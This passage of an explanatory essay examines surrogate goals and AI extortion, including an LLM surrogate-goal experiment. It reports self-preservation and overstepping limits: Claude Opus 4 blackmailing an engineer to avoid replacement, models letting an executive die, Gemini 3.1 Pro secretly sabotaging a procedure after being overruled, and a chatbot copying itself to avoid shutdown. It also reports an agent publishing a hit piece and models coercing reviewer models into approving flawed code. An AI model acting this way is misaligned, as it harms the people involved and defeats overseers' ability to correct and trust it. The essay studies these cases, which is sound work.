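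The two sides may struggle to agree on an improvement if each prefers a different one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared several kinds of improvement on 50,000 random two-player games at each size, from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made improvements more common and more valuable but tended to make choosing between them harder. Oesterheld has also identified a gap in the case for the whole approach, since showing that a surrogate goal is better than what the charity would otherwise have done doesn't show that it is better than every alternative, such as refusing all demands.

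The Center thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. Developers might, for example, forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

### An experiment with language models

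In April 2026, Caspar Oesterheld, Maxime Riché, Filip Sondej, Jesse Clifton and Vincent Conitzer published *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, which contains what they believed were the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tested whether a language model could treat a threat to burn money exactly as it would an ordinary threat.

The team had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model only has to decide whether to give in, and the team sampled 20 answers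 per scenario to estimate how often it would.

Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The team therefore added instructions explaining which threats a rational person would take seriously. They then compared four ways of creating the surrogate goal:

1. A prompt explains surrogate goals to the model and asks it to adopt one.
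2. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones. The team did this with GPT-3.5, training it on 69 scenarios and testing it on the other 32.
3. A short program (known as scaffolding) consults the model three times in separate conversations. The model first checks whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a second conversation rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat. In a third, the model sees only the rewritten version and decides what to do.
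4. The last method uses the same three steps, but with a model that the team had fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The team separated the conversations partly because a model might be less likely to give in if it has information showing that the threat is harmless. Kovařík raised a similar objection, and the three-step method addresses it by withholding that information from the model when it decides.

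Fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats most closely, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The team measured error as the squared difference between two probabilities of giving in, so an error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

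A surrogate goal should also not change the rest of a model's behaviour. To test this, the team wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat, such as a bushfire approaching a house with cash inside. The table shows roughly how far each method shifted the models' choices in these scenarios.

| Method | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5 at most, depending on the model |
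| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | a little over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | about 9 |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | more than 10 |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall much, but it became far more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with various statements. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on test scores or on responses to ordinary threats. The three-step method did best overall because it handled surrogate threats almost as well as fine-tuning did and caused fewer side effects.

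The models are old by now, as the team fine-tuned them in April 2024. A bigger limitation is that no strategic threatener took part. The scenarios fix which threat the model faces, so the experiment can't show whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal, switch to threatening it, or find a way to exploit it. A model that responds equally to both threats gives him no particular reason to switch. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the model somewhat less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this would also change how it treats people who have never heard of its surrogate goal.

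The threats in the scenarios are also modest, such as spreading rumours or forcing someone out of her home. None involves mass suffering, and each has an obvious harmless counterpart of equal cost. The team expects such counterparts to be harder to find in more complicated situations, for instance when the ordinary threat would draw in a third party and the harmless one would not. For a threat to torture simulated minds, the counterpart might be a threat to waste the same computing power on meaningless calculations. Nobody has tested whether a model would respond to both in the same way.

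### Could people or movements do this?

In a footnote, Baumann allows that a society might manage to instil a fairly arbitrary goal in its next generation. He also suggests that people's anger at the burning of a flag or a holy book might be a surrogate goal of sorts, standing in for the success of the country or religion. He calls this debatable and presumes nobody planned it.

Burning a flag injures nobody, yet some people would give up a lot to prevent it, so the comparison shows that people can care deeply about a symbol. But flag burning doesn't fit the other requirements well. It takes almost no money or effort, so it is much easier to threaten than an attack on a country. People who revere flags also spend effort protecting them when nobody is making threats. And a government that wants another country's territory usually won't accept burning that country's flag as a substitute.

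The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions two closer precedents but warns that the comparison has important limits. In single combat, two champions fight in place of their armies. In counting coup, a practice of the Plains peoples of North America, a warrior could win honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. Both customs depended on opponents recognising them, and the man with the hens may never have heard of surrogate goals.

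An organisation might manage better than a person, because it doesn't have to feel anything. The Center points out that a target only needs a policy of giving in to surrogate threats as often as it gives in to equally credible threats against what it originally cared about. A charity could copy the three-step method by having a clerk rewrite every threatening letter so that it mentions hens, then having a manager decide based only on the rewritten letters. But the man would have to trust the charity to do this, and its donors would have to accept that it sometimes pays people not to burn their own money.

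A movement's members would also need to coordinate. Baumann gives the example of a woman whose relatives also want her to live. If they each choose a different surrogate goal, someone who wants to pressure the whole family may go back to threatening her life. Similarly, the ten people in town who care about hens would need to share a surrogate goal and tell potential extortionists what it was.

In theory, a charity that refuses every demand could benefit too. If both sides had already committed themselves, the man would burn his banknotes and spare a thousand hens. But a charity that never pays has no past payments to show that it cares about banknotes. It would have to convince him some other way, and if it failed, he would have no reason to choose the banknotes over the hens.

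## Would a powerful AI system choose to threaten suffering?

The man with the hens has few other ways to get $5,000 from the charity. An advanced AI system might have many ways to achieve its goals, and threatening to cause suffering could easily be one of the worse ones.

### Wouldn't ordinary threats work better?

In *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, Woods imagines telling the president of the United States that 10⁵⁰ simulated beings will be tortured for a billion subjective years unless he obeys. The president would dismiss this as crazy and go back to work. He would care much more about an identifiable American victim who might cost him votes. Woods grants that a few readers of esoteric philosophy might take the threat to simulated beings seriously. But they also have families, careers and funding, and anyone prepared to torture simulated minds would be prepared to go after those too.

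This is hard to dispute when the target is a private person. Once the threatener learns that she has a daughter, it can threaten to harm the daughter without studying the mother's ethics or working out whether she means what she writes.

Organisations are harder to frighten in this way. Someone who wants a large sum from a charity has to scare enough board members to win a vote, and any one of them could go to the police. A threat against the hens puts pressure on the whole board at once and gives it a respectable reason to pay. A director who hands over the charity's money to protect her own child is stealing it, but a board that spends the money on saving hens can say that donors gave it for that purpose.

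An AI system has no children or career to threaten, but if its designers built it to protect human values, a threatener can attack its computers or the people it protects. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives an example of the first kind of attack, in which someone extorts an AI system by hacking it to limit its resources. If the system needs its computers only to protect people, though, a direct threat to those people should influence it at least as much as a threat to its computers.

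Woods's argument also counts only against strange threats, and a conventional threat can still involve suffering on a large scale. The president would certainly listen to someone who could cut off a city's water in July. So the argument is a reason to expect fewer threats against simulated minds, but not much of a reason to expect fewer against living people.

### Why threaten when it could take?

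An AI system that could run trillions of minds in torment would control vast computing power and presumably the means to defend it, so it might not need to bargain with anyone.

In the earlier model, a demand for 100 earns the threatener 51 on average if the target has a 60 per cent chance of giving in. If the threatener could steal the 100 for certain, theft would be better unless it cost more than 49. At a 20 per cent chance, the threat earns only 7, and theft is better unless it costs more than 93. Theft also involves no demand that the target could refuse, so no hens are killed to punish a refusal.

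Some things are difficult to steal, such as a password that only one person knows or another agent's agreement not to attack. Hurting people is also often easier than taking what they have. Someone who could poison a reservoir might be unable to run the city it supplies. An AI system may therefore go through a stage at which it could do terrible harm but couldn't yet take what it wanted. At that stage, though, it would still risk being switched off, and a threat would reveal what it was doing, so it might do better to act in secret.

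The usual reply to the argument from power is that several AI systems of similar strength might exist at once, so none could simply take what the others had. In one online discussion, a commenter suggested that if even one of them had good values, the rest would have an incentive to threaten living people in order to blackmail it. Another participant pointed out that people would first have to succeed in giving an AI system good values, a rival would have to appear before that system could prevent it, and the rival would have to prefer blackmail to its other options. If these conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all three would be one in eight. The first commenter still thought the danger likely in a world with ten to a hundred such systems.

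Having more AI systems would mean more that could make threats, but also more bystanders that could punish a threat, as in the example of the ten people who care about hens. Many of the systems might also be near copies of one another, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives as a reason they might avoid aggression, much as Baumann's updateless agent might decide never to extort anyone.

The argument from power seems strong if one AI system dominates the world, but much weaker if several systems share power. A dominant system could still cause enormous suffering for other reasons, but it would have little use for threats.

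### Can anyone prove that a simulation suffers?

To use simulated minds as leverage, a threatener has to convince the target that it has the computers to run the simulations, that it would run them, and that the simulated minds would feel pain. It may have no way to show that they would feel pain, because philosophers disagree about whether digital minds can suffer at all. The participant who listed the conditions above thought the rival AI would have to solve the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes give rise to experience, and then prove its solution to the target.

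A threat can work even if the target isn't certain that the simulations would suffer, because she can act on a probability. Suppose the target with w = 0.5 thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they would. At a credibility of one half, avoiding a threat of 1,000 units is then worth only 2.5 to her instead of 250, so she won't pay 100 to avoid it. But if the threatener can create a hundred times as many minds at little extra cost, avoiding the threat is worth 250 to her again.

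However, a threatener that can't prove that simulated minds suffer may also be unable to prove that it has carried out its threat. The target would see only a busy computer, so many of these threats might be bluffs. Bluffs are less likely if the target is an AI system that can inspect the programs.

Threats against existing people or animals are more convincing than threats against simulated victims. Few people doubt that hens can suffer, and anyone who controlled the ventilation in a poultry shed could show within the hour that the threat was real. But the threatener would need access to that particular shed, and the farmer could open the doors. The shed also holds a limited number of hens, whereas simulated victims could be created easily in unlimited numbers and would be harder for others to rescue.

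### Whom would public statements expose?

The importance of these doubts, and of what people say in public today, depends on whom the AI system is threatening.

AI could make threats against individuals much cheaper. If a personal letter costs 0.05 to write and the threatener never intends to carry out the threat, a demand for 100 is profitable as long as more than one person in 2,000 gives in. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that growing skill at hacking, without better defences, could make extortion cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. At such low cost, a threatener could write to everyone, so it wouldn't need published essays to choose its targets. It could still use them to tailor each letter, for example by threatening hens in one and the recipient's daughter in another.

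Present-day statements could affect the outcome most directly here, since their authors are alive and easy to find. But each author can give only a limited amount, and ordinary threats would usually work better on her. Her own software might also affect how she responds. In their experiment on surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues told models to ignore any threat that didn't harm the user, and to assume that the user had typical values unless they knew otherwise. An assistant with those instructions would probably ignore the letter about the hens unless it had learned that its user cared about them.

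Governments and companies have much more that a threatener could take. A threatener would already know that governments want to protect their citizens and that companies want to keep their customers, so it would learn almost nothing from a private person's essays on suffering. Advocacy could matter if it changed official policy. For example, a government that passed a law to protect digital minds would show that it cared about victims whom most governments ignore.

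The greatest suffering might come from one AI system threatening another that holds compassionate goals. The threatener would want to know the target's goals. Developers already publish some of this information, and a rival could learn more from it than from any activist's essay. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how each company wants its models to behave, and notes that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini.

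The commenter who raised the danger of blackmail between AI systems expected the systems to hide their real preferences because of it. That would be a problem for the people responsible for the systems, who need to be able to check what a system is trying to do. It would also rule out surrogate goals, since a threatener has to know about the surrogate.

Essays written today could still matter by influencing the people who design AI systems. If those designers build a system that gives extreme weight to suffering, a rival can use suffering as a threat. If the essays also persuade them to make the system reliably refuse threats, the rival may have no reason to try. Either way, the rival's incentive depends on what the designers build, and a designer who held the same views but never published them could build the same system.

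### Have AI systems blackmailed anyone?

AI systems have made such threats in experiments. In the Anthropic test mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4 could read a fictional company's emails, which showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. As Nolan (2025) explains in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, the researchers left it only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. They also encouraged it to consider long-term consequences. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* cites the model's system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a new model, as saying that it chose blackmail 84 per cent of the time.

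Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models would cancel an emergency alert and let a company executive die. Anthropic called that scenario "extremely contrived". It also acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real situations usually offer other options.

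Critics thought the blackmail test was too artificial to reveal much. One of them rewrote it so that the company was only switching a product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a competitor's model, and made the staff behave more professionally. The model blackmailed someone in one of 30 runs, but in about half of them it still tried to prevent the change, for instance by leaking the affair to colleagues or inventing technical problems. When the critic removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's goals from one version, all ten runs were harmless. But removing the instruction from Anthropic's original scenario didn't stop the blackmail. One of the original researchers agreed that the tests were unrealistic in many ways, but replied that nobody wants Claude to blackmail people even in a situation like that.

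Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a related criticism of other well-known tests. In one, a chatbot apparently copied itself to another server to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had told it to achieve its goal at all costs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disputes the idea that any system with a goal will also try to preserve itself and gather power, since a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't first accumulate all the world's resources. But she also says that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role. Likewise, the target of a threat has to worry about what the system will do, whether or not it has desires.

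Threatening to expose an affair is very different from threatening mass suffering. Exposure would hurt the engineer himself, so the threat didn't depend on his caring about anyone else, and the model could carry it out with a single email. A threat of mass suffering requires the power to hurt many victims and a target who would give something up to protect them. The experiments show that models sometimes use leverage they happen to find, but they provide very little evidence about whether a model would create or seize victims to gain leverage.

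They also provide little evidence about the effect of public statements. The engineer hadn't announced that he was worried about his affair coming out. The model learned of the affair from private emails, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly predicts that AI surveillance tools will supply private information for use in threats.

### Where do newer models stand?

According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. How reassuring this is depends on how the models learned to pass. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on examples in which the AI also explained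 its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent.

Training a model on scenarios close to the test can improve its score without making it behave well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore prefer methods that teach general principles. A chance to threaten mass suffering would be very unfamiliar, so a perfect score on a test about an office affair is weak evidence of whether a model would make such a threat if it could.

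Lynch and colleagues looked for new problems in more recent models, and none of their four main examples is blackmail. In one, a fictional research team planned to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as the team's assistant, had objected and been overruled. It reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would probably restart it, so it secretly replaced a file to make the procedure do nothing. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Of the other 11 models, only one interfered secretly, and it did so once.

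Gemini's behaviour fits the earlier point about secrecy. It could achieve its goal directly without threatening anyone, and an open threat would have warned the team. But the researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario until they found some, so their figures can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini's output also included a remark that it might be in a test.

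Real cases are rare. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a popular Python charting library, rejected a contribution from an AI agent. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him. Lynch and colleagues regard this as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into changing his mind. But the agent seems to have published the attack without threatening to first, which makes it look more like retaliation than extortion. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent later apologised.

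In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the change isn't evidence about extortion in particular.

### What happens when one model threatens another?

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the first study of coercion between AI agents, *Inter-Agent Influence*. In three of their settings, one model asked a reviewer model to approve something it should have rejected under the rules, such as computer code with a security flaw. The researchers told the first model to use coercion and gave it the means to disrupt the reviewer's work or put a named person at greater risk of financial or reputational harm. The second option is close to moral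 coercion because the victim is a third party.

Telling the first model to use coercion raised approvals by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. Even the 6 points may overstate the effect of threats, since the models nearly always argued their case as well, and more attempts gave the reviewers more chances to approve. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats in these settings, succeeded in 18 per cent of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened the reviewer every time and succeeded in 13 and 12 per cent.

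In another setting, two models negotiated the time of a meeting for their users. Without undue pressure, the first model got its preferred time in about 3 per cent of runs. With coercion it did so in 54 per cent, but another 45 per cent ended with no meeting, which was worse for both users. In most of these failed runs, the other model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. A threatener would have much less to gain if it expected to face such a model often.

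When told to make threats, some models did so far more often than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run of the review settings, and put the named person at greater risk in 64 to 91 per cent of them. Across all the settings with coercion, Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. These results don't show how often the models would threaten anyone without instructions. There is some evidence from war games, though. Smith and colleagues cite *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, among examples of models making threats and acting on them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which models governed eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts even when they had peaceful alternatives.

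The reviewers' responses are more encouraging. When they rejected a request after a threat, they identified the coercion in 80 per cent of cases and said in 77 per cent that it did not affect their decision, even when refusing put the named person at risk. When they approved a request after a threat, they never gave the threat as their reason. Smith and colleagues point out that this could mean the threats had no effect, or that the accompanying arguments let the reviewers give in without admitting it.

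These reviewers could ignore the threat more easily than an AI system with compassionate goals could. They were applying a set of rules, and the named person's welfare wasn't part of the assessment. A system that existed to protect that person would have to weigh the threatened harm against the threatener's demand, as the charity has to with the hens. Smith and colleagues didn't test such a system.
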